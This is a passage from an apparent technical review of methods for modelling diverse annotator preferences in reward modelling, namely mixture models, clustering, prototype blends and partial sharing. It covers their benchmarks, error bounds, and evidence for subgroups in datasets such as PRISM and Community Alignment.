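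The gains were smaller in other experiments. On HelpSteer2, a dataset with five criteria, MiCRo scored 78.3% and the single model 76.3%. When both were trained on about 700,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested on RPR, MiCRo scored 81.1% and the single model 80.0%. The large advantage on RPR therefore seems to depend on training data in which the criteria conflict by design.

### Longer rankings at lower cost

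MoPLEx uses EM to fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to rankings. It assigns each ranking to a group separately, without using annotators' identities, but it can still use the links between comparisons within a ranking. For each group, it produces an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a shared language model. Four adapters add 13.5% to the number of parameters, and twelve add 40.5%.

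Longer rankings make training expensive. With twelve groups and 26 responses per prompt, scoring everything takes 312 passes through the language model for each ranking. Li and colleagues reduce this by fully computing the scores of only a few randomly chosen responses, called anchors. With six anchors, the number of passes falls to 72. For each remaining response y, they estimate the score from the anchors $y_1,\dots,y_a$:

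$$\hat s(y)=\frac1a\sum_{i=1}^{a}\Big[s(y_i)+\nabla s(y_i)\cdot\big(e(y)-e(y_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $e(y)$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at the model's input, and the gradient $\nabla s(y_i)$ measures how the score would change if those numbers changed slightly. If one anchor has a score of 2.0 and the gradient predicts a rise of 0.3, the estimate from that anchor is 2.3 for the new response. If the estimate from a second anchor is 2.1, the final estimate is their average, 2.2.

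Li and colleagues report a squared relative error below 5% on UltraFeedback, for language models with up to 34 billion parameters. A squared relative error of 4%, for example, corresponds to a typical error of about 20% of the score. They measured it only for responses whose input representations differ from the anchor's by at most 25%.

Without the approximation, training with more than 20 responses per prompt exceeded the 48 GB of memory on an A6000 GPU. Using two anchors cut running time by a factor of two and memory by a factor of three. In a test with 26 responses, accuracy was 63.8% with two anchors and 76.4% with six, though Li and colleagues call the performance with two anchors comparable to full computation. Six anchors with 32 responses performed 4.6% better than the best fully computed version, which used 20 responses, and reduced running time by a factor of 1.6 and memory by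 a factor of 1.9.

The table summarizes the three designs.

| | EM-DPO | MiCRo | MoPLEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pairs or choices of the best of several | Pairs, then a few hundred pairs with context | Rankings, extended with generated responses |
| Annotator information | Which labels come from the same person | None | None |
| Unit of assignment | Annotator | Label | Ranking |
| Output | One language model per group | Several reward models and a router | One adapter per group |
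| Base model in main tests | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 0.6 billion parameters |
| Reported cost | About 15 minutes per DPO run on eight H100s | Up to 4 hours on four A6000s | About 8.5 hours on one A6000, including generation |

The methods' resource requirements are not directly comparable because the base models and datasets differ. All three methods also require choosing the number of groups in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues used validation data to choose four, even for the experiment with three personalities. Shen and colleagues found that too few groups reduced accuracy, while too many did little harm at first but made the router harder to train. On data with twelve groups, MoPLEx's accuracy was 65.2% with four adapters, 76.4% with twelve and 76.7% with sixteen.

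### The MoPLEx benchmark

Li and colleagues compared MoPLEx with three mixtures of pairwise models: MiCRo, EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method that alternates between assigning annotators to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward model. They also included DPO and LiPO, which fit a single ranking. Clustering accuracy is the share of test rankings a method puts in the right group, under the best matching between its groups and the true ones. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs the method orders correctly.

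| Method | Clustering, UltraFeedback (4 groups) | Clustering, PERSONA (12 groups) | Ranking, UltraFeedback | Ranking, PERSONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| LiPO | – | – | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

Random assignment would be right 25% of the time with four groups and 8% with twelve. If the groups are matched afterwards using the test rankings, these figures rise to about 28% and 17%, by a rough calculation. The pairwise mixtures therefore recovered almost nothing on either dataset. This may be partly because pairwise labels can't always identify a mixture, and partly because the test doesn't include the linked labels that EM-DPO was designed to use.

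MoPLEx's 57.1% accuracy on PERSONA is harder to explain, because each test ranking there is a single comparison with only two possible outcomes. If twelve equally common groups judge the same kinds of prompts and responses, a rule that guesses the group from the outcome can name only one group per outcome, so it is right at most 2/12 (17%) of the time. Higher accuracy is possible only if something other than the preference helps identify the group, such as prompts or responses that differ between groups. Adding generated responses doesn't change this limit, because their place in the ranking is the same for every group. The limit doesn't apply to UltraFeedback, where four responses can be ordered in 24 ways.

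The ranking accuracies have a different problem: the procedure described in the paper's appendix favours any mixture over a single model. The mixture first infers the group of each test ranking, and that group's model then predicts the ranking. MoPLEx's group weights don't depend on the prompt, so it has to infer the group from the ranking it is about to predict. If twelve models each guessed at random on a pair, at least one would almost always agree with the annotator. However, the pairwise mixtures scored only about 50% on PERSONA, which suggests that the actual procedure may have differed from the description.

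In the ablations, Li and colleagues removed one part of MoPLEx at a time and measured ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback.

| Version | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.0% |
| Every score computed exactly | 75.6% |
| Pairwise comparisons instead of Plackett–Luce | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One Plackett–Luce model instead of a mixture | 65.5% |

Each figure averages three runs, and the difference between two figures has a standard error of about two points. Only the mixture clearly matters, though the evaluation problem applies here too. The version with pairwise comparisons is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, like the three competing methods, but it scored 11 points higher than the best of them. Most of MoPLEx's advantage must therefore come from something other than the Plackett–Luce model, perhaps the generated responses or the way Li and colleagues tuned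 each method. They report no clustering accuracy for these versions, so we can't tell from the ablations why it jumped from 27% to 71%.

Truthfulness was an exception to the average result. On it, MoPLEx ordered 70.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 72.2% for DPO and 74.5% for LiPO, neither of which fits groups.

The datasets also represent real annotators poorly. UltraFeedback's four groups are scoring criteria, and Li and colleagues kept only prompts on which the criteria produce different rankings, leaving 3,612 rankings for training and 452 for testing. Real annotators would agree on many prompts and weigh several criteria at once, which would make their groups harder to separate. PERSONA's twelve annotators are simulated from demographic profiles and together have only 1,905 training comparisons. The base model, Qwen-3-0.6B, is small by current standards, and the methods might rank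 differently with a larger one.

Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, on different test sets and with a much smaller base model than the developers of EM-DPO and MiCRo used in their main tests. MiCRo beat its single-model baseline by 2 to 16 points in its developers' main tests but scored below DPO on both of Li and colleagues' datasets. EM-DPO roughly matched a single model on the opinion polls and scored 8 points below DPO on PERSONA. An independent comparison would need several labels from each annotator, so that EM-DPO could link them, and would have to assign each person to a group using labels outside the test set.

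## How much data grouping saves and what errors it adds

Grouping annotators reduces random error but adds systematic error when people in the same group judge differently. Comparisons of whole training methods can't separate the two effects because the methods also differ in their models and tuning, but looking at a single kind of choice is enough to show both.

### Fifty annotators and one kind of choice

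Suppose 50 annotators each compare a short answer with a long one on ten prompts. Half of them choose the short answer 80% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. An analyst wants to estimate the first half's rate, p = 0.8.

The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. If the analyst pools N labels, and a share c of them come from people whose rate differs by δ, then

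$$\text{mean squared error}\;\approx\;\frac{p(1-p)}{N}+(c\,\delta)^2$$

| Labels used | Number of labels | Average estimate | Variance | Squared bias | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's own | 10 | 0.80 | 0.0160 | 0 | 0.0160 |
| Everyone's | 500 | 0.60 | 0.0004 | 0.0400 | 0.0404 |
| The correct group's | 250 | 0.80 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.0006 |
| A group with a tenth of its labels from the other half | 250 | 0.76 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 | 0.0023 |

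Compared with using one person's labels, pooling labels within the correct group reduces the squared error by a factor of 25, lowering the typical error from about 13 percentage points to 2.5. Pooling everyone gives the lowest variance but the highest total error. If a tenth of the group's labels come from the other half, the squared error more than triples, but it is still only a seventh of the squared error from one person's labels. The group loses its advantage over one person's labels when that share reaches about 31%.

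More labels reduce the variance but not the bias. With 100 labels per annotator, an estimate from one person's own labels would have an error of 0.0016. An estimate from the group with a tenth of its labels from the other half would have an error of 0.0017, nearly all of it bias.

### Sorting people with the same labels

The table's figures are for annotators who have already been sorted into groups. With only ten labels per annotator, even an analyst who knows how often each group chooses the short answer will sort some people wrongly. The best rule puts anyone who chose the short answer at least seven times into the first group. On average, that group then contains 22 of the 25 people who belong in it and 1.4 who belong in the other group.

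The group's average rate is 0.83, with a mean squared error of about 0.001. The rate is slightly too high, despite the outsiders, because the rule removes members of the first half who happened to choose the short answer less often. Wu and colleagues avoid this kind of error by forming clusters on one sample and fitting scores on another.

The error is largest for the three people the rule puts in the wrong group, because they get that group's rate of about 0.40. Across all 25 members of the first half, the average squared error is 0.020 with sorting and 0.016 using only their own ten labels, so sorting makes their estimates worse on average. For the other half, sorting reduces the error from 0.024 to 0.010, because the rule misplaces fewer of them.

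Weighting by membership probabilities, as EM does, avoids much of this error. Someone who chose the short answer six times has a 44% chance of belonging to the first half. Weighting the two rates by these chances gives an estimate of 0.58 instead of 0.40. The average squared error is then about 0.010 in both halves.

Grouping saves far more data when a person's group predicts many kinds of choice. Suppose the two halves differ in the same way on five kinds of choice, with ten labels per person on each. Sorting people on all 50 labels misplaces about one in a thousand members of the first half. Each of the five estimated rates then has an error below 0.001, compared with 0.016 when estimated from one person's labels alone.

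### Joining annotators with similar weights

Off-C²PL, Liu and colleagues' clustering method, applies this idea to responses described by many features. It uses existing data to choose good responses for one target annotator, and it doesn't assume that every annotator saw a balanced set of comparisons.

The method first fits a separate set of weights $\hat\eta_u$ to each annotator's labels, using the Bradley–Terry model and a penalty on large weights. It then computes a margin of error $c_u$ for each fit. Let $z$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison. The method adds up the matrices $zz^\top$ over each annotator's comparisons to get an information matrix $M_u$. Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(M_u)$, measures how much information the comparisons provide about the combination of features they cover worst. With $d$ features, $c_u$ is roughly proportional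 to $\sqrt{d/\lambda_{\min}(M_u)}$.

The number of labels alone would be misleading. If an annotator's 1,000 comparisons are all between responses that differ in length but not in tone, the data contain no information about which tone that person prefers, and the margin stays wide.

The method joins annotators u and v if

$$\lVert\hat\eta_u-\hat\eta_v\rVert \;<\; t-\alpha\,(c_u+c_v)$$

where t is the similarity threshold and α, which is at least 1, makes the rule more cautious. Suppose t is 0.6, α is 1 and the fitted weights are 0.3 apart. With margins of 0.1 each, the limit is 0.4 and the method joins the pair. If one margin rises to 0.35, the limit falls to 0.15 and they stay apart. Uncertainty therefore counts against joining, and if the margins are correct, two joined annotators have true weights less than t apart.

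Finally, the method pools the target's labels with those of everyone joined directly to the target, and refits the weights. Two people can both be joined to a third without being joined to each other, so the method doesn't divide people into fixed groups. When choosing responses, it subtracts a penalty from scores that depend on poorly covered features.

### The error bound

Liu and colleagues measure error by the gap to the best choice. This is the average score, according to the target's true weights, that the target loses because the method picks a different response from the best one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that

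$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt d\,\left(1+t\sqrt{N_{\text{other}}}\right)}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{other}}$ is the number of pooled labels from people whose true weights differ from the target's, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue for the pooled data. The 1 in the brackets represents noise, and the other term bias. Pooling more data reduces both by raising $\lambda_{\min}$, but only if the added data provide information about the weakest direction.

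The trade-off is easier to see if the comparisons cover all directions well enough for information to grow in proportion to the number of pooled labels, N:

$$\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{a}}\left(\sqrt{\frac1N}+t\sqrt{\frac{N_{\text{other}}}{N}}\right)$$

The constant a measures how well a typical comparison covers the least-covered direction. Pooling four times as many labels halves the noise term. The bias term depends on the share of labels from people with different tastes, so adding labels doesn't shrink it if that share stays the same. A higher threshold lets in more labels and lowers the noise, but it increases the bias both directly and by admitting more of these people.

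In the example with 50 annotators, bias was proportional to the share of outside labels. The bound uses the square root of that share, which is about 0.32 when the share is 0.1. The bound has to cover unlucky arrangements of comparisons, so actual bias can be much smaller.

If t is no larger than the smallest true distance between groups, the method never joins annotators from different groups, and the bias term disappears. However, the guarantee is too cautious to use directly. With the experiments' 768 features and up to 1,000 labels per annotator, each margin would be above 1 under the theorem's assumptions, whatever the penalty on large weights. The theorem limits weight vectors to length 1, so two of them can't be more than 2 apart. With any threshold that guarantees zero bias, the method would therefore join no annotators.

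In practice, the distance between groups is unknown. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from the people whose weights clearly differ from the target's. An analyst can set t to the smallest lower estimate of these people's distances from the target, which limits bias, or to the smallest upper estimate, which limits noise. If nobody clearly differs, both formulas set t to zero and the method pools no data. That is a poor result when everyone agrees, or when each person has so few labels that pooling would help most.

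The method doesn't need exact groups. If tastes vary continuously, the bound counts all the target's neighbours as people whose tastes differ from the target's, but a small t keeps the bias small, and the neighbours' labels still reduce the noise.

### Tests of Off-C²PL

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on 40 simulated annotators, assigned at random to eight groups. Each annotator's true weights were the group's weights plus a small personal variation. They also tested it on the Reddit TL;DR summaries, using the 42 of 76 annotators who had each given more than 1,000 labels, and sampled 1,000 labels from each. Both tests used between 100 and 1,000 labels per annotator.

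The table shows how much smaller Off-C²PL's gap was than the gap of each alternative.

| Alternative | Simulated annotators | Reddit annotators |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clusters | 88.1% | 61.5% |
| DBSCAN clusters | 89.1% | 80.1% |
| One model for everyone | 95.1% | 82.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| Each annotator's own labels | 3.4% | 86.2% |

DBSCAN forms clusters where many points lie close together. The headline reductions of about 61% and 80% come from comparisons with the two clustering methods on the Reddit data.

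On the simulated data, Off-C²PL was only slightly better than fitting each annotator separately on their own labels. The small gap probably reflects large samples, since Liu and colleagues report that separate fits were clearly worse with few labels and became competitive above 80% of the data. Off-C²PL's lead over K-means was about eight times its lead over separate fits, so bad groups added far more error than they removed. K-means was also at a disadvantage because the researchers set its number of clusters to the square root of the number of annotators, or about six, so it had to merge some of the eight true groups.

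On Reddit, K-means did better than separate fits, and Off-C²PL's gap was close to zero with about 400 labels per annotator. Because these annotators' true preferences are unknown, Liu and colleagues fitted weights to the full dataset by maximum likelihood and treated the choices those weights implied as the best ones. The Reddit gap therefore measures distance from another fitted model, and a method can come close to that model without predicting the annotators' choices well. The earlier study of the same dataset found that grouping raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

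It is also unclear whether the researchers fitted a separate optimum for each annotator or one for everybody. Using each person's own labels should approach the separate optima as the sample grows, while pooling all the labels should approach a shared one. Yet the gap was about seven times as large as Off-C²PL's with individual labels and about six times as large with pooled labels. Accuracy on labels held back from each annotator would be easier to interpret.

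In the simulation, the gap grew as the number of features rose from 100 to 800. On the Reddit data, reducing the features from 768 to as few as 100 made no noticeable difference. This suggests that fewer features may be enough for real text, which would make each annotator's weights easier to estimate.

### Asking for the missing information

Off-C²PL can't fix a gap in coverage if the annotators it joins all lack the same information. The active version, A²-Off-C²PL, therefore asks the target annotator for more labels. Each time, it chooses the comparison that maximizes

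$$\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}$$

where M is the information matrix of all the labels so far. This favours pairs of responses that differ in ways the existing data cover poorly. After each answer, the method updates M and refits the weights.

Suppose the pooled data contain 500 units of information about length and 20 about tone, and each new comparison adds one unit about one or the other. One hundred random comparisons, split equally, would raise tone to 70 units. The active method would use all 100 on tone and raise it to 120 units. The margin of error for tone would then be about a quarter smaller than with random comparisons.

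If only a few directions are badly covered, the saving can be larger. Liu and colleagues prove that when d* of the d directions are weak enough, N chosen comparisons raise the smallest eigenvalue by at least about N/d*. Spreading the same labels evenly over all directions would raise it by only N/d. So if a single direction is weak, one chosen comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones. The proof assumes the method can find a pair of responses that differs in any direction it needs. For text, this could mean writing two answers that differ in tone but not in length or accuracy, which isn't always possible.

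In the experiments, the method started with 20% of the data and then collected 500 more labels. Its gap was 57.5% smaller than with 500 randomly chosen comparisons on the Reddit data, and 18.0% smaller on simulated data. It also beat a method that chose comparisons actively but had no earlier data, by 87.6% on the Reddit data and 58.7% on simulated data. The comparison with random choices is more informative because both methods start with the same data.

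Five hundred extra labels from one person is a lot. If 40 annotators have provided 200 labels each and a developer collects the extra labels from only one of them, the total is 8,500. Doing this for everyone would bring it to 28,000. Collecting 400 labels from each person from the start, which was enough for a near-zero gap on Reddit, would take 16,000. Active selection therefore suits adapting to a few people better than modeling the whole population.

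### Sharing part of the model

Annotators don't have to share all their weights to benefit from each other's data. Park and colleagues analyze a model in which everyone shares a function ψ that reduces the d original features to k new ones, and each annotator has their own k weights:

$$s_u(x,y)=\eta_u^\top\,\psi\big(\phi(x,y)\big)$$

The new features might represent qualities such as length, tone and accuracy, which each annotator values differently. With 50 annotators, 4,096 original features and k = 8, separate models would have about 205,000 weights in total. If ψ is linear, the shared model would have about 33,000, including eight for each annotator.

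For n annotators with m labels each, their bound on the gap has the form

$$\text{gap}^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{k\,C}{nm}+\frac{k+\log n}{m}$$

where C measures how complicated the shared model is. The first part is mostly the cost of learning ψ, which all annotators split between them. The second part is the cost of learning one person's weights, and more annotators don't reduce it. Park and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can bring the gap below the order of $\sqrt{k/m}$, so halving it takes four times as many labels from that person.

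The theorem requires annotators' weights to vary substantially in all k directions. If the annotators fall into only three groups, and everyone in a group has the same weights, those weights span at most three directions, so k can be at most 3. Once ψ has been learned, adding a new annotator requires estimating only k weights.

The same paper gives a bound for hard groups, in which noise shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of labels per annotator, so halving the noise takes 16 times as many labels. The bound also includes an error that depends on how much each annotator's data differ from their group's. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their method of proof, which must cover every possible grouping, so the bound doesn't show that hard groups need more data in practice. Its main noise terms also depend on the labels per annotator rather than the group's total,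 so they don't reflect the main benefit of pooling.

### Placing annotators between prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, allow a person to fall between groups. Their model learns K prototypes, which are typical sets of preferences, and describes each annotator as a blend of them. In one version, the annotator's score for a response is

$$s_u(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}\,s_k(x,y),\qquad w_{u,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{u,k}=1$$

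Annotators with a weight of 1 on the same prototype form an ordinary group. If one prototype gives short answers a score 2 points higher than long ones and another does the reverse, an annotator with weights of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second prefers short answers by 1 point. In another version, each annotator has an ideal point, and responses score higher the closer they are to it.

The blend can't go beyond the prototypes, so someone who prefers short answers with a gap of 4 is modeled with a gap of at most 2. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model won't generalize to new people outside the range of its prototypes.

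They prove, for a linear version of the ideal-point model, that the labels needed per annotator grow in proportion to K instead of the number of features. But this holds only when the number of annotators is at least on the order of the number of features squared, or about 590,000 annotators for 768 features. With 50 annotators, the same formula gives about 12,000 labels each, ignoring constants, because so few people supply the labels needed to learn the common part. The bound for new annotators also has a term that falls only when more people take part in training, however many labels each person gives.

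The main text experiment used a version of Reddit TL;DR in which the labels depend on summary length. The larger group prefers the longer summary, and the smaller group prefers the shorter one. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred summary. Personalized DPO learns individual or group preferences for people in the training data but treats all new people alike.

| Model | People in the training data | New people |
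|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Personalized DPO, individual | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| Personalized DPO, five clusters | 91.1% | 54.6% |
| PAL, small | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL, large | 92.8% | 91.6% |

PAL's lead over personalized DPO on new people is large mainly because PAL received ten labels from each of them, which personalized DPO could not use. The task is also unusually easy to personalize, since one comparison is enough to show whether someone prefers long or short summaries.

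On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between generated images, PAL beat the previous best model even with a single prototype, so that improvement can't come from modelling differences between people. When the researchers added red and blue filters to images and gave two artificial groups opposite colour preferences, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a single model.

### Choosing between groups and partial sharing

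Hard groups and partial sharing can have nearly the same number of common weights. With 768 features, three group models have 2,304 weights, as does a linear map from 768 features to three. But with hard groups, each annotator's labels only have to identify the right group, while with partial sharing they have to determine the annotator's position on a continuous scale.

Suppose earlier data have established the 80% and 40% rates from the first example, and a new annotator gives some labels. The analyst can estimate this person's rate by using their observed rate, assigning them to the likelier group, or using their observed rate but keeping it between 40% and 80%. The table shows the mean squared error for someone whose true rate is 80% and for someone halfway between the groups.

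| True rate | Labels | Own rate | Likelier group | Between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.009 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 80% | 50 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 10 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.018 |
| 60% | 20 | 0.012 | 0.040 | 0.011 |
| 60% | 50 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.005 |

With ten labels, placing people between the groups is safer than assigning them to one, because an unlucky sample moves the estimate only part of the way toward the wrong group. With 50 labels, assignment is almost always correct, and someone who belongs to a group benefits from its precise rate. For someone halfway between the groups, the assigned group's rate is always wrong by 20 points, no matter how many labels are collected.

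Assigning each person to a single group needs less data when people fall into a few distinct types and each person gives enough labels to identify their type. Partial sharing is better when tastes vary continuously, or when people agree about some features and differ on others. It needs enough annotators with varied preferences to learn the common part, unless an existing language model already provides suitable features.

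### When grouping does not pay

Grouping is not worthwhile if the groups are too similar. If the two halves in the first example preferred the short answer 80% and 77% of the time, pooling everyone would give an error of 0.00056 for the first half. Using only that half's labels would give 0.00064, because dividing the labels increases the variance by more than it reduces the bias. With these sample sizes, pooling everyone is better whenever the difference is below about 3.5 percentage points.

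Slightly larger differences can justify grouping in principle, but finding the groups takes many labels. An analyst needs roughly 200 labels per person to separate people with rates of 80% and 70% while misplacing about 5% of each type. With that many labels, the estimate of each person's own rate would have a typical error of about three percentage points, which may already be accurate enough. If the labels cover only one kind of choice, finding the groups takes more labels than many developers would have needed without grouping. The extra labeling is easier to justify if the same groups predict preferences on many other prompts.

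Very small groups save little, and one misplaced person can easily make their estimates worse. Pooling two people with ten labels each and the same 80% rate halves their error, from 0.016 to 0.008. Adding one person with a 40% rate raises the pair's error to 0.024, which is higher than the 0.016 each had alone.

A developer can check for these problems by holding back some labels from every annotator and forming the groups without them. Models trained on the groups should predict the held-back labels better than one model for everyone, a separate model for each person, and a model that shares only some of its weights across annotators.

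## Evidence for subgroups in real preference data

Methods for finding subgroups can work well on simulated annotators, but researchers build the subgroups into the simulation, and real annotators may not form any. The test on held-back labels can show whether they do, by comparing a model for each subgroup with one model for everyone and with a separate model for each person. The subgroup models should also predict those labels better than models for groups based on age, gender or country, which a developer can form without searching for subgroups.

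Few datasets allow this test. Anthropic's widely used helpfulness and harmlessness data have no subgroup or demographic annotations, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes. PRISM, a 2024 dataset, links each rating of a chatbot response to one of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, but the participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one annotator. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 annotators and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

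### Groups that predict new ratings

The strongest positive result comes from survey answers and toxicity ratings. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a short description of a person's values from some of their ratings, and a second model use the description to predict their other ratings. To form groups, the researchers drew 100 descriptions at random and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted people's ratings when each person was matched to the most suitable one. They then placed new people in these groups using some of their ratings and tested the predictions on the rest.

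They measured usable information about a person by how far the prediction loss fell compared with a model that had no information about that person. For example, if the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with all of the person's example ratings, and 0.94 with only their group, then the group preserves 60% of the usable information (0.06 of the 0.10 drop).

Two groups preserved 60% on DICES, where 160 people rated toxicity, and 51% on OpinionQA, a US opinion survey with about 10,000 respondents. With eight groups, predictions on both datasets were roughly as good as with a separate description for each person. Groups were less useful for hate speech, where they preserved at least 20%. They still outperformed the best demographic grouping of similar size. Demographic facts added little to predictions except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation helped.

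This study makes all three comparisons, but mostly on tasks other than choosing between chatbot responses. It includes about 8,000 PRISM choices, too few for a clear result.

*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts annotators of English tweets into three clusters by how they label sexism, and finds no significant link between the clusters and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. The paper treats this as a reason to use behavioural clusters instead of demographic groups. But clusters formed from noise would have no link with demographics either, so the clusters still need to be tested on new labels.

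### Weaker results for chatbot responses

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for stable differences in how people choose between chatbot responses and found none that improved prediction. Their model gives everyone the same reward weights plus a personal adjustment. For 200 Community Alignment annotators with a median of 225 comparisons each, the shared weights predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the reward model the researchers started from. The personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise, and didn't improve it even for the 37 annotators with at least 250 comparisons.

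The researchers also predicted each person's choices with weights fitted to a different, randomly chosen person. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, these weights predicted choices as well as the person's own. For synthetic annotators with planted differences, an annotator's own weights were 40 points more accurate than another annotator's. When the researchers planted a preference in PRISM's data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so PRISM has enough labels per person to reveal a strong difference.

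This test could still miss a weak difference. Suppose a fifth of annotators tend to disagree with the majority on a tenth of comparisons, where they choose the minority's preferred response 70% of the time. Even a model that knew who they were and where they disagreed would gain only 0.8 percentage points in overall accuracy. Personal adjustments have to be estimated from each person's labels, and noise in those estimates could cancel the gain. Group adjustments might do better because they pool labels from several people, but Eldagla and colleagues did not test them. They also took their text features from an existing reward model, which may not represent the qualities people disagree about.

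A single reward model transfers fairly well to new people. *PEBS* (2026) trained one on pooled PRISM comparisons, and it predicted 64% of choices by 278 participants it had not seen. It is unclear how much of the remaining 36% comes from stable differences between people, because noise and a weak reward model would also cause errors.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which: an ordinary Llama model, one prompted with information about the participant, one trained on everybody's PRISM preferences, and one trained on the same preferences that also learned a set of numbers for each participant. People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the model that learned numbers for each participant was only marginally better than the one that didn't.

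This is a hard test because preferences may change over two years. The pooled model can also adapt to users without information about who they are. Kirk and colleagues point out that users with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a model can learn which style suits which kind of prompt. For example, if people who want brief answers mostly ask factual questions, a pooled model may learn to answer factual questions briefly.

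The responses in PRISM may also be too similar to reveal differences in people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that, because of this similarity, standard training methods struggle to learn from PRISM how preferences vary along major lines of cultural difference. If all four responses to a political question are cautious and neutral, we can infer little about a person's politics from their choice.

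### Counting orderings in a mixture

Chawla and colleagues looked for subgroups without using annotator identities. After their test rejected a single ordering for most language models, they fitted mixtures of up to five orderings to the same choices and to human answers on Moral Machine dilemmas. For each comparison, their model draws ordering $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Then, with probability $\alpha_k$, it picks either option with equal probability; otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores.

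They summarize the weights by the effective number of orderings:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k \pi_k\log\pi_k\Big)$$

Two orderings with equal weights give an effective number of orderings of 2, while weights of 90% and 10% give 1.4. The human answers had weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which give about 2.6. The table shows all the estimates, with an asterisk marking each fit that did not converge.

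| Annotator | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

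In the largest human ordering, people spare children and pregnant women and sacrifice executives and criminals. In the next largest, they spare doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. These look like recognizable moral views, but the weights are shares of comparisons, not people, so the same result could come from two groups with different views or from individuals who waver between them. The estimate of 2.6 also depends on the assumed shape of the noise, as with other mixtures fitted to anonymous comparisons.

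Chawla and colleagues tested whether the method could recover known mixtures of orderings from generated data. With one ordering, the recovered scores were almost exact. With five, the method recovered the weights well in their detailed example, but the scores were less accurate, especially for orderings with smaller weights. Recovery was also poor when most choices were random or when there were many similar orderings. The paper reports reliable recovery for up to four orderings, but the tests it lists used one, two, three and five.

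The estimates of 4.89 and 4.86 are the least certain because they are close to the maximum of five, so the true number could be higher, and because recovery is known to be worse in that range. Each of the four marked fits failed at least one check on whether the fitting algorithm's four separate runs agreed and explored the possible solutions properly. Their averages may therefore depend on which solutions the runs happened to reach.

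Chawla and colleagues also hid some pairs of items during fitting and predicted the choices between them. The mixture predicted these choices better than a single ordering did mainly for moral dilemmas and half-lives. For jokes and city populations, the mixture had little or no advantage, even though the table shows several orderings for most models on both tasks. A count above 1 is therefore weak evidence unless the extra orderings also improve prediction.

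When a language model supplies the training labels, consecutive labels may follow different orderings. If the model follows only one ordering, its labels can leave out a minority view. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices resemble the largest human ordering, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but show no sign of the next largest. Gemma 3 12B's overall ranking is almost unrelated to Gemma 4 31B's, with a rank correlation of 0.06, so the two rankings put nearly half of all pairs in opposite orders. Replacing one model with the other could change a large share of the labels.

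For factual questions, different orderings reflect different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among 50 US cities by population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. Denver is the 19th-largest US city. Asking the model many times and taking the majority answer would make such labels more consistent, but not necessarily correct.

### Other explanations for disagreement

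Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, cite several recent datasets in which annotators disagree on a substantial share of comparisons. Their reward model describes this disagreement without subgroups, by giving each response an average score and a measure of how much that score varies. An analyst has to rule out other causes before attributing the variation to subgroups.

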